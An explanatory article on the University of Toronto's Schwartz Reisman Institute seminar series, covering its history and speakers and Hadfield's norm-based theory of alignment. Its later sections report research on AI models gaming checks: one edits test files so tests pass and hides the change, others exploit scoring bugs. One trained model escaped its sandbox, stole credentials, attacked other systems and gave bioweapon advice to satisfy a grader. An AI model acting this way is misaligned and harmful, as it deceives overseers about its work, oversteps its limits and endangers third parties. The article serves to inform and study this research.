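# The Schwartz Reisman Institute Seminar Series at the University of Toronto

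## How the seminar began and how it has changed

The SRI Seminar Series is a free public series of talks on artificial intelligence (AI) and society. The University of Toronto has run it since September 2020 through its Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI), which posts recordings online. Speakers have included lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists, economists and linguists, some of them employed by AI companies. The series is therefore a useful sample of what researchers in different fields think about AI, although one institute chose the speakers.

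The talks on AI safety rely on a few terms. Alignment means making an AI system act as people want it to. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language; ChatGPT runs on one. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. Reward is the numerical score that developers train a system to increase.

SRI owes its existence to the $100 million that a Toronto couple, Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, gave the university in March 2019. It was the largest donation in the university's history, according to the University of Toronto's *$100-million gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman will power Canadian Innovation* (2019). The money also went towards a 750,000-square-foot complex for research and start-ups. The university finished the west tower in 2023, according to the Schwartz Reisman Innovation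 Campus' *Founding Donors*, and several recent seminars have met on the site.

### From Zoom to a mixed format

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and of strategic management and the founding director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, gave the first seminar on 16 September 2020. She spoke on why the science of AI needs a science of normativity, meaning a group's practice of classing behaviour as acceptable or not and steering members towards what is acceptable. The institute planned 45 minutes of talk and 45 minutes of discussion, sent registered guests a Zoom link about an hour beforehand, and promised a recording. The format has barely changed. Seminars run for 90 minutes on Wednesdays at 12:30, with a 45-minute talk followed by open discussion.

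The pandemic kept the early seasons on Zoom, and most of the speakers were local. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series returns for 2021–22 academic year* (2021) lists 26 speakers from the first season. Twenty of them held a post or affiliation at SRI, so the season also introduced the institute's own members. Several sessions dealt with COVID-19, while others had little to do with the pandemic, or even with AI in any narrow sense. For example, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series* page of recordings for that year includes Peter Loewen on the barriers to algorithmic government and David Lie, who would later direct the institute, on smartphone security.

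Most speakers soon came from outside the university. The winter 2022 programme included speakers from DeepMind, Harvard, Berkeley and the Australian National University. In fall 2022 the Schwartz Reisman Institute hosted the roboticist Julie Shah, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen and the computer scientists Moshe Vardi and Barbara Grosz within five weeks, none of them from Toronto. The institute's *Upcoming SRI Seminars explore the societal implications of AI systems* lists eleven speakers for winter 2023, ten of them from outside the university. The outside share has been a little lower since then, at nine of twelve in winter 2024, eight of ten in winter 2025 and seven of ten in fall 2025. All of these line-ups are as announced, and a few of the talks were moved or cancelled.

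In-person sessions returned in fall 2022, but the series remained mainly online even after the pandemic. Hadfield spoke at the university's Faculty Club on 19 October, in what the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Judging facts, judging norms* (2022) called a special in-person session, and the institute streamed the talk on Zoom. The economist Avi Goldfarb spoke at the university's business school in January 2023. By fall 2024 the institute had settled on one in-person event a semester, also streamed, according to the University of Toronto's *SRI seminar series returns to explore new questions* (2024). It scheduled two for winter 2025.

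The seminar series had held 38 talks by January 2022, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series returns for 2022 to explore the latest research*. It had drawn more than 2,500 participants by January 2024, according to the institute's *SRI Seminar Series presents cutting-edge research on the social impacts*. In January 2025, the institute's *Upcoming SRI Seminars showcase new insights on cutting-edge AI research* introduced Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, as the 100th presenter.

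Based on these numbers, the series held about 20 talks a year between 2022 and 2025 and drew a fairly small live audience. At that pace it would have reached about 80 talks by January 2024, so 2,500 participants works out to a little over 30 per talk. The true average may be higher, because the institute does not say whether someone who attended ten talks counts once or ten times. The recordings presumably reach more people than the live sessions, but the announcements include no viewing figures.

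### Changes of leadership

Hadfield directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) from its founding in 2019 until December 2023. Kelly Lyons, a professor in the Faculty of Information, became interim director on 1 January 2024. Hadfield remained Schwartz Reisman Chair, the professorship attached to the institute, until June. The permanent successors started on 1 July 2024, according to the institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024). Lie, a computer security researcher, was appointed director for four years. The university split the chair in two and appointed Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, Toronto computer scientists who work on AI safety, for five years each. Both were also working at the time with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models.

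Hadfield moved to Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, and the series continued without her. Its next season began in September 2024. The Schwartz Reisman Institute has recordings of Terry Flew's talk on trust and the media, given on 18 September, and Grosse's talk on "rogue AI", given four weeks later.

The seminar programme suggests that these appointments were only partly a turn from law towards AI safety, because safety researchers had been coming for years. The institute chose Grosse to open the 2021–22 season, long before he held the chair. For winter 2023, with Hadfield still director, it booked Ethan Perez, who led a safety team at Anthropic, to talk about using language models to evaluate language models, and Owain Evans of Oxford to talk about truthfulness.

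### Who has spoken

The twelve speakers below come from all seven seasons, if fall 2026 counts as the start of the seventh. The last column shows how certain each date is, since an advance notice is weaker evidence than a recording.

| Speaker | Date | Field | Talk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deborah Hellman | 21 October 2020 | Law | "Big data and compounding injustice" | Recording |
| Travis LaCroix | 9 December 2020 | Philosophy | "The tragedy of the AI commons" | Recording |
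| Richard Watson | 19 January 2022 | Evolutionary theory | "An antidote to Universal Darwinism" | Advance notice |
| C. Thi Nguyen | 21 September 2022 | Philosophy | "Transparency is surveillance" | Recording |
| Gillian Hadfield | 19 October 2022 | Law | "Judging facts, judging norms" | Advance notice |
| Iason Gabriel | Winter 2024 | AI ethics | "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" | Advance notice |
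| Roger Grosse | 16 October 2024 | Computer science | "On the origin of rogue AI" | Recording |
| Christopher Summerfield | 15 January 2025 | Neuroscience | "The Habermas Machine" | Advance notice |
| Virginia Dignum | 22 January 2025 | Responsible AI | "Beyond the AI hype" | Advance notice |
| David Duvenaud | 15 October 2025 | Computer science | "The big picture of LLM dangerous capability evals" | Recording |
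| Kate Larson | 25 February 2026 | Computer science | "Who decides what AI values?" | Recording |
| Helen Nissenbaum | 23 September 2026 | Technology ethics | "The bystander privacy problem" | Events archive |

The Schwartz Reisman Institute announced a talk by Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, for 12 March 2025, but cancelled it two days before, according to an update to the institute's *Open-ended and AI-generating algorithms in the era of foundation models* (2025). Clune gave the talk on 17 September instead. The institute posted a 90-minute recording in October, which is covered in a viewer's lecture notes, *Open-ended and AI-generating Algorithms in the Era of Foundation Models* (cnfjlhj and Codex, 2026).

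Brad Knox, of the University of Texas at Austin, also spoke later than planned. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series continues in fall 2025 with leading voices* (2025) lists his talk for 19 November 2025, on fitting the objectives of learning systems to human goals. He spoke on 28 January 2026, about the harm that AI companions can do.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series*, its page of recordings for 2025–26, gives the wrong year for Larson's talk. It lists the talk under winter 2026 but dates it 25 February 2025. The institute's events archive and the calendar of the University of Toronto (2026) both place it in February 2026, and 25 February fell on a Wednesday, the day of the seminar, in 2026 but on a Tuesday in 2025.

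The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Art in walled gardens* (2025) advertised a talk by Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, for 12 November 2025. No recording has appeared with the others from that season, so it is unclear whether the talk took place. The count below leaves it out.

### What the recent talks are about

That leaves 22 sessions from September 2025 to November 2026. Recordings exist for 16 of them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute (2025) posted a notice of Semra Sevi's talk on voting chatbots the day it took place, and the institute's events archive lists the five talks of fall 2026. The table lists each talk under one main subject, based on its title and abstract.

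| Main subject | Talks | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Law, government and public participation | 5 | Ryan Calo, Semra Sevi, Saffron Huang, Joel Leibo, Onur Bakiner |
| Alignment and the safety of AI models | 4 | David Duvenaud, Peter Salib, Kate Larson, Zhijing Jin |
| Privacy and computer security | 3 | Bruce Schneier, Helen Nissenbaum, Thomas Ristenpart |
| How people deal with AI systems | 3 | Anastasia Kuzminykh, Brad Knox, Lydia Liu |
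| Language and misinformation | 2 | Saadia Gabriel, Kyle Mahowald |
| How machines learn and understand | 2 | Jeff Clune, Huili Chen |
| Education | 1 | Hamsa Bastani |
| Health | 1 | Mamatha Bhat |
| Military uses | 1 | Lucy Suchman |

Alignment and model safety thus account for four of the 22 talks, or a little under a fifth, though the count depends on judgement. Salib, a law professor, proposes legal rights for AI systems, but the talk counts as safety because the rights are meant to prevent a catastrophic conflict between people and AI. One could reasonably add three more talks: Huang on how the public can shape AI, Leibo on rights and duties for AI agents, and Knox, who traces some of the harms of AI companions to badly chosen training objectives. That would make seven, just under a third, so alignment is not the main subject of the series under any sensible classification.

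Most of the remaining talks are about what AI does to people who use it, or who have it used on them. Bastani, of the Wharton School, presented three field studies. According to the abstract in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unpacking the unintended consequences of AI in education*, unrestricted access to ChatGPT made students learn less in the short term. In chess academies, letting students decide when to ask an AI for help also hurt their learning. In the third, more hopeful study, students who had practised on deliberately misleading examples became much better at catching ChatGPT's mistakes. The harm to learning came from tools that answered when asked, and didn't depend on a model pursuing a goal of its own.

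Knox's subject is closer to alignment, though the evidence is more limited. The abstract of the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Harmful traits of AI companions* describes four traits in detail, including that the relationship has no natural end and that a company may withdraw the product, and mentions fourteen more. Knox and colleagues call the causal links they propose speculative and offer them as hypotheses for others to test.

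Bhat spoke about selecting patients for liver transplants, where several AI agents might weigh clinical, ethical and social considerations together. Ristenpart spoke about digital security when the attacker is a partner or a relative. Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, rejected the premise, shared by many of the other speakers, that AI is "the driving technology of our age". In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Closed worlds and the constitutive outsides of artificial intelligence*, she presents her lecture as part of a movement against this idea and uses American plans for data-driven warfare as her example.

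All four talks on alignment and model safety took place between October 2025 and March 2026. Fall 2026 had none, although Bakiner's survey of AI governance included technical safeguards, and Chen asked how anyone could tell whether a machine understands. That semester had only five sessions, so the absence could easily be chance.

The seminar probably ran every two weeks in fall 2026, whereas talks in earlier seasons were usually a week apart, with some gaps. The fall 2026 talks were on 23 September, 7 and 21 October, and 4 and 18 November. The events archive that lists them is incomplete, since it omits Knox's talk, but it is unlikely to have missed every second session. However, there was no announcement of a new schedule on the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's happening* page in early December 2026, and SRI held a conference on psychology and AI on one of the Wednesdays without a talk,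 28 October. It is not known whether the series will remain fortnightly.

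## Hadfield's case that alignment depends on human norms

In the first SRI seminar, in September 2020, Gillian Hadfield argued that developers cannot align a machine by giving it a list of rules. As any lawyer knows, nobody can write a rule that settles every case in advance, so the machine will eventually meet a case that the list does not cover.

Hadfield then called values "the equilibria of a normative system", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's recap of the talk, *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that lasts because each person expects the others to keep to it and so has reason to do the same. Such patterns shift, as when a driver sees many cars run a red light late at night and concludes that this is acceptable, even though it is illegal. Hadfield's own example was the face mask, which would have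 looked out of place on the street in 2019 but was normal a year later. A fixed list of values would therefore go out of date, as well as having gaps.

People cope with gaps and changes through normative infrastructure, meaning the courts, rules, customs and informal sanctions that a group uses to settle and enforce its norms. Hadfield concluded that an aligned machine must be able to read this system and take part in it.

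The first two steps are hard to dispute. The conclusion is more doubtful, since a developer could also keep updating the list, or train a model to use its judgement in cases the list doesn't cover. Hadfield's main reason for wanting more than these measures comes from contract law.

### Contracts with gaps

The Schwartz Reisman Institute recommended *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) as reading for the opening session. The paper compares the reward that a developer gives a machine with a contract between an employer and a worker. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. Contracts have such gaps because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot enforce terms about things they cannot verify. Sometimes the parties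 leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge decide when more is known.

Most of these reasons have a counterpart in AI, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard badly specified rewards as normal and largely unavoidable. Better measurement does not always help. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less of the teaching that is hard to measure, so a flat salary may work better. Similarly, a developer might do well to reward a self-driving car less for speed, so that it stays courteous to other drivers.

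Their central example, borrowed from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. One day a vase is in its path. The robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker on the same terms would walk around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom cover what the contract leaves out. She knows that a court might make her pay for the vase, that her employer might fire her, and that her friends might think her a fool.

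Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that if the developer added a penalty for breaking things, this would only move the problem. The boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients themselves might believe that breaking it would anger the gods. The robot needs the worker's ability to predict what the people around her would condemn.

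The analogy between the worker and the robot is weakest on motive, because the robot has no wages or reputation to lose and no conscience. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest designing the robot to count an action as a loss whenever it predicts that a community would judge the action wrongful. This works only if the robot predicts those judgments accurately. They offer no experiment, and they call it a conjecture that any robust solution to alignment must draw on norms from outside the reward.

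### Why a group might need pointless rules

Predicting what a community will condemn is difficult partly because many norms serve no visible purpose. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes his arrows too long and decorates them with bright feathers, and the others mock him. An AI system that learned only what helps an arrow fly would also break the group's norms.

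Hadfield uses the term "silly rule" for a rule that has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, though it may mean a great deal to the people who follow it. She argues that such rules exist because they provide easily obtained evidence about whether the group still enforces its important rules.

The paper tests this in simulated groups of 100 members. In each round, every member decides whether to stay or to quit and score zero. Those who quit never return, because outside the group they learn nothing that could change their minds. The program pairs off the rest, making one the potential victim and the other a bystander. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the others never do. A third party obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains a point when the third party obeys and loses a point otherwise.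 If the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change. Punishers lose a small amount from their score each time they show that they will punish.

Members know everything except the proportion of punishers. Costs aside, membership is worthwhile only if that proportion is above one half. Each meeting shows a member whether one more person is a punisher, and she revises her estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

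Such evidence accumulates quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a newcomer thinks it equally likely that her new group punishes 90% or 50% of violations, and then sees it punish three out of three. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 in the stricter group and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 in the laxer one. The chance that she has joined the stricter group is therefore 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), or about 85%. She would have risked almost nothing to learn this if the violations were about hats, but much more if they were thefts and she was the victim.

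In the simulation silly rules add meetings without replacing the important ones. Where 90% of meetings concern silly rules, a member makes ten observations in the time in which she would otherwise make one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran 1,000 groups at each setting and found that the value of this depends on how much the members already know:

| Situation | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|
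| 60% are punishers, and members are confident of it | Harmful: the rules cost something and teach nothing |
| 60% are punishers, but members have become unsure | Helpful if punishing is cheap: about 75% of groups survive 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average |
| Only 40% are punishers, and members are unsure | Most groups collapse within a few time steps, sooner than groups with fewer silly rules |

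In the second situation, a member who meets a single non-punisher lowers her estimate from 60% to 40%, which is below the break-even point. Without silly rules, she may well leave a good group after one bad experience. In the paper, adaptability has the narrow meaning shown in the third row. Members discover sooner that the group is no longer worth belonging to, but they cannot repair it or change its rules.

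The result also assumes that the same people punish both kinds of violation. If a town enforced its dress code strictly but ignored fraud, a newcomer who inferred from the dress code that fraud was punished too would be wrong. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. In the opening talk, Hadfield reported that learning agents with silly rules withstood disturbances more easily.

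An AI system should therefore learn which rules are silly as well as which ones people enforce. If it treats all enforced rules as equally important and can't follow them all, it will compromise on safety rules as readily as on dress codes.

### Judging facts and judging norms

In her October 2022 talk, Hadfield added evidence from people. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), which Hadfield co-wrote, examined a common shortcut in building systems that detect rule violations. Developers ask people to label facts, such as whether a comment contains obscene language, and then apply the rule by simple logic. The study tested whether people who judge the violation directly reach the same result.

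The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they collected 2,000 images or short texts, and 20 people labelled every item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, labellers did not see the rule and said yes or no to whether each feature was present. A single yes counted as a violation. In the normative condition, labellers read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

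The two methods gave different results, though logically they should agree. The share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation differed by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. The factual method usually produced the higher share. People who knew they were judging whether a rule had been violated tended to give close cases the benefit of the doubt, perhaps because a wrong accusation seems worse than a wrong description.

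Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third condition to check whether the gap arose because the normative labellers knew more about the situation. Labellers in this condition answered the factual questions but were also given context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. The gap remained, and for meals and pets the added context made no significant difference to the factual answers.

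Models trained on the factual labels were similarly harsh and wrongly reported more violations. This reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. On forum comments, using normative labels improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.54%, while switching to a larger model with factual labels improved accuracy by only 2.12%. Results for comments varied a good deal between runs, however.

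This is strong evidence that a system meant to judge violations should be trained on examples from people who were judging violations. It also supports Hadfield's first step, since people did not apply even a three-part rule mechanically. It does not test her wider theory. All the labellers came from one online marketplace, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they worked alone, judging invented rules that no community enforced. The remedy is also a better set of stored judgements, while Hadfield's theory implies that no stored set will be enough for long.

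### Can language models read a community's norms?

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026), with Hadfield as senior author, tested the theory more directly. It tested AI agents for what she calls normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which norms a community enforces. A newcomer agent joined two established agents in answering difficult exam questions. The established agents shared their reasoning only with agents that followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they replied "No response."

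The researchers chose 48 such norms, all arbitrary, so that the newcomer could not know them from its training. Newcomers that only remembered the last ten debates stayed below 30% accuracy, even with a leading model. They did better with an added component that looked for norms and edited their answers, though success varied widely with the type of norm and the model.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied these too. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the component's description of the norm also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying takes more effort, so the researchers limited answers to 200 words and introduced demanding habits, such as writing a sonnet first. The newcomers mostly kept copying. With the strongest model running the component,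 both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

The newcomer was a small model, and it could not ask anyone what the rule was, as a person might. The result still suggests, as Hadfield had argued, that ordinary training does not produce normative competence. But it is also a problem for her advice, because a developer who relied on agents to pick up local norms today would get agents that learn from noise in the behavior around them.

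### McIlraith's considerate agents

Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist who was an associate director of SRI when she spoke in the series, starts from the same problem of incomplete objectives but tries to solve it without norms. In her abstract, she proposes that an agent should consider how its actions affect others' wellbeing and ability to act.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, a paper that McIlraith co-wrote, turn this into a formula. While the agent is working, it receives its ordinary reward r₁ times a weight α₁. When it finishes, leaving the world in state s′, it also receives a term for everyone else's prospects:

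**final reward = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)**

Each V is a value function, which estimates how much future reward others can expect from state s′. P(V) is its probability, the sum runs over all the candidate value functions, and γ discounts future reward. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients", and the agent ignores everyone else when α₂ is zero.

Giving an agent a small share of another's reward can be enough to make it considerate. In one simulation, two agents need the only key to a factory. A selfish first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other is stuck and scores −123. By returning the key, the first agent would lose one point and the other would gain 90. Because both act at the same time, the first agent receives a share α₂ of the other's reward directly. It therefore returns the key when α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011.

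But the agent needs a list of value functions for the people it may affect, with a probability for each, and Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain one. Different people's rewards may also be on different scales, and someone has to choose the caring coefficients. In another example, an agent that cares ten times as much about a gardener as about itself builds a fence around her flowers, and a third agent then has to take a longer route. Whether building the fence is considerate depends on who is entitled to what, and norms settle that sort of question.

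In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue that an aligned agent does not have to conform to social norms, which they see as useful tools or by-products. They imagine a robot cook that cleans up a student kitchen and leaves some milk because other people will need both. Hadfield thinks the robot has to learn the rules of the house, whereas McIlraith sees those rules as a shortcut to the residents' welfare.

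### When the norms are bad

The difference matters most when a rule is unjust. Suppose the residents decide to keep one student out of the kitchen and punish anyone who lets him in. A considerate agent would give his interests some weight, if its designers had included him. An agent that only predicted and avoided punishment would help exclude him. This is the main objection to Hadfield's view. Conflicts between communities add to it, since an agent may have to deal with several communities at once.

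Answering questions during *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, Hadfield (2025) agreed that terrible value systems exist but called this "the human problem". She said researchers would not solve it by choosing good values and building them in, because the result would be fragile and undemocratic. When an audience member worried that institutions might drift away from people as AI agents took over their work, she replied that an agent can align with an institution without having a vote in it.

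*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) contains her best reply. Societies reform their norms through institutions. Legislatures and courts came to require that people wear seatbelts and that businesses serve customers of all races, and social order did not collapse. An agent that follows the institutions would follow such reforms, whereas one with a fixed list might preserve the old injustice. Institutions also settle conflicts between groups. For example, American law lets a religious community shun members who dress immodestly, but does not let it abuse children.

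This argument is persuasive mainly where people can change the rules. Hadfield and colleagues write about democracies, which they characterise partly by a commitment to the equal worth and dignity of all. An agent could not derive that commitment from whatever norms its community enforced, so the theory seems to need at least one fixed value after all.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests a different standard, which is what everyone affected would agree to. It treats rules as stored answers to that question, to be reconsidered when circumstances change. The excluded student would then count, since he would be unlikely to agree to his own exclusion. But predicting such agreements takes much the same knowledge of other people that McIlraith's agents need.

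### Institutions for AI agents

Hadfield's recent work is mostly about the institutions that AI agents would need. In the 2025 talk she criticised constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model to revise its answers to fit a written charter. She argued that a charter is of little use without something like a court to settle what its general terms mean. Anthropic's 2026 constitution partly meets this criticism by favouring judgement over rigid rules, an approach that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers, in principle, more robust to change. But even good judgement does not give users a way to appeal when they disagree with the model about what a principle requires.

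Hadfield and colleagues therefore propose "model specification institutions", in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would set standards for AI agents and give rulings that an agent could look up while working. A purchasing agent might check whether it may drop a supplier because a local politician wants revenge on an opponent. These institutions are still only a proposal, and they would face the existing disputes about who should sit on such bodies.

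AI agents also lack more basic infrastructure. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that they have no equivalent of the birth registration and identity documents that give people access to the legal system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools for tracing actions to particular agents or people, influencing how agents interact with the world, and detecting and remedying harm. Tracing is the most urgent of these under Hadfield's theory, because a community cannot sanction an agent it cannot identify.

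## Talks on what AI models may do on their own, and how to test them

Hadfield worries about what AI systems fail to learn from the people around them. Several other speakers have worried more about the unintended behaviour that training can produce, which developers may not notice unless they test for it.

### Two talks from early 2023

Testing for unknown behaviour takes a great many questions, which are slow to write by hand. On 18 January 2023, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Ethan Perez of Anthropic discussed using language models to write them. Given a description of some behaviour, such as agreeing with whatever the user says, a model can draft hundreds of questions, which researchers then put to the same model or another one. The Institute's *Discovering language model behaviors with model-written evaluations* (2023) describes the research Perez presented as successful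 and reports that it revealed new behaviours. A model may write irrelevant questions or share the blind spots of the model it is testing, so people still need to check the questions.

Four weeks later, Owain Evans gave a talk titled *Truthful language models and AI alignment*. In the abstract, he asks for models that are accurate, don't manipulate people, and are calibrated, meaning no more confident than their record justifies. He thought such models might help align more advanced AI and reduce misinformation.

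*Truthful AI* (2021), which Evans co-wrote, distinguishes a truthful model, which says what is true, from an honest one, which says what it believes. A model that believes a superstition and repeats it is honest but not truthful. Truthfulness is easier to test because testers don't have to establish what the model believes.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures how truthfully language models answer 817 questions that some people get wrong, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

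Larger models generally did worse. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Larger models probably did worse because they are better at imitating human text, including its mistakes.

These figures describe the models of 2021. The researchers kept 437 of the questions because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, so the figures were not meant to estimate everyday accuracy. Lin and colleagues also trained a small version of GPT-3 to mark the answers. It agreed with human markers 90% to 96% of the time on models it had not seen, an early sign that models could help test other models. To make models more truthful, they recommended training them to do something other than imitate text. Developers have since done a lot of this training, which has created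 other problems.

### Grosse's account of how a model could go rogue

On 16 October 2024 Roger Grosse asked how an AI system could come to carry out a malign plan that no human intended. He wanted an account that started from language models, which seem to have little in common with the idealised long-term planner assumed in older arguments about catastrophic risk. The abstract of *On the origin of rogue AI* (Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2024) outlines the argument.

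Grosse argued that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes complex behaviours more compressible, meaning that they take less information to specify. For example, a model might find the file that contains the tests, change it so that everything passes, and not disclose the change. To produce this behaviour in an untrained network, someone would have to set a vast number of weights, the numerical values that determine the network's output. A pre-trained model already has some representation of files, tests and concealment, so a small adjustment may be enough.

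This in turn gives evolutionary searches a smoother "fitness landscape", a map on which each point is a possible version of a model and the height of the ground is its score. An evolutionary search tries small variations and keeps those that score higher. It makes no progress on a flat plain with a few isolated peaks, but it can climb if slopes lead up to complex behaviours.

Finally, Grosse argued that such searches could lead to reward hacking, consequentialism and punishment. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, and consequentialism here means choosing actions for their results. All three behaviors can raise a score whether or not the developer wants them. Grosse concluded that if the hypothesis is correct, larger models will make possible several routes to catastrophe that had previously existed only in philosophical thought experiments.

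The step about search has since gained some support. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, took pre-trained models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, added small random changes to the weights, and measured how often the score improved. They call this the solution density:

**δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]**

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ε for the random change, s for the score and m for the required improvement. If 30 random changes out of 1,000 raised accuracy by at least five points, the density for m = 5 would be 3%. The density rose steadily with the size of the model, and it was high enough that the researchers could often match standard training methods by testing random changes, keeping the 50 best variants and combining their answers by vote. In a separate experiment with a tiny network, useful variants were common near the trained weights only after training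 on several kinds of signal, so varied pre-training seems to matter as well as size.

Gan and Isola conclude that once a model has reached this state, the method of search makes little difference. This supports Grosse's argument, because developers mostly do not train models by literal evolution. But Gan and Isola measured accuracy at tasks such as mathematics and programming, and some of the gains came from better formatting. They did not look for cheating or measure how much information it takes to specify a behaviour. Also, a landscape with many peaks is not necessarily smooth.

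### Does training produce reward hacking?

There is much more evidence that reward hacking happens. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. The models showed that they understood users did not want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked. Telling them to stop had little effect. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR's figures for one set of trials. A model cheated 80% of the time with the original instructions, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

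*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tried to find the cause more systematically, using eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model is a customer service agent that has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers checked whether it withheld the link more often from angry customers. In another, the model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing. The grading program checks only the format, so an invented summary scores as well as a real one. Every leading model tested cheated at least some of the time in most settings.

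They then compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for its results. Cheating was between 32% and 170% more frequent after the training. On average it rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others, perhaps because so much of the training was on coding problems. This is good evidence for part of Grosse's last step, since the training increased cheating even on tasks unlike those it used. Some of the rise may only reflect greater ability, however, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to have a chance to cheat.

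None of this shows that pre-training made the cheating easy to find. Reward hacking is older than large language models. Rogero recalls a simulated boat that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race, and a program for detecting pneumonia that partly relied on recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray. In both cases, a flawed score and a process that optimised for it were enough to produce the behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested language models in simple grid-shaped worlds, similarly attributes reward hacking to using imperfect scores with capable models.

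Grosse could accept all this and reply that his hypothesis explains why the hacks have become so elaborate, rather than why they exist. Researchers could test his hypothesis directly by giving models with different amounts of pre-training the same flawed score and the same search, then counting how many attempts each model needed to find a particular hack. They could adapt Gan and Isola's measure of density to do this.

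The evidence on scale is mixed too. Rogero cites a report by the coding software company Cursor that more capable models generally cheat more, with OpenAI's models as an exception. *SpecBench*, a study Rogero also cites, found the opposite. Grosse argued that scale would make new kinds of misbehaviour possible, which could be true even if developers get better at suppressing the ordinary kinds.

### From cheating to the pursuit of outcomes

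In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) investigated whether minor cheating, such as editing a test file, could lead to a model going rogue. At Anthropic, they trained a model in the company's Opus class on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its isolated test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The model they started from never made an unauthorised attack, so the training is the likely cause.

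A model might do such things from a narrow habit, without any regard to results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a way to check. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards a compact style of programming while the developer prefers a longer style, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure, the "grader gap", is the difference in how often the two copies use the compact style:

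**grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the developer prefers it**

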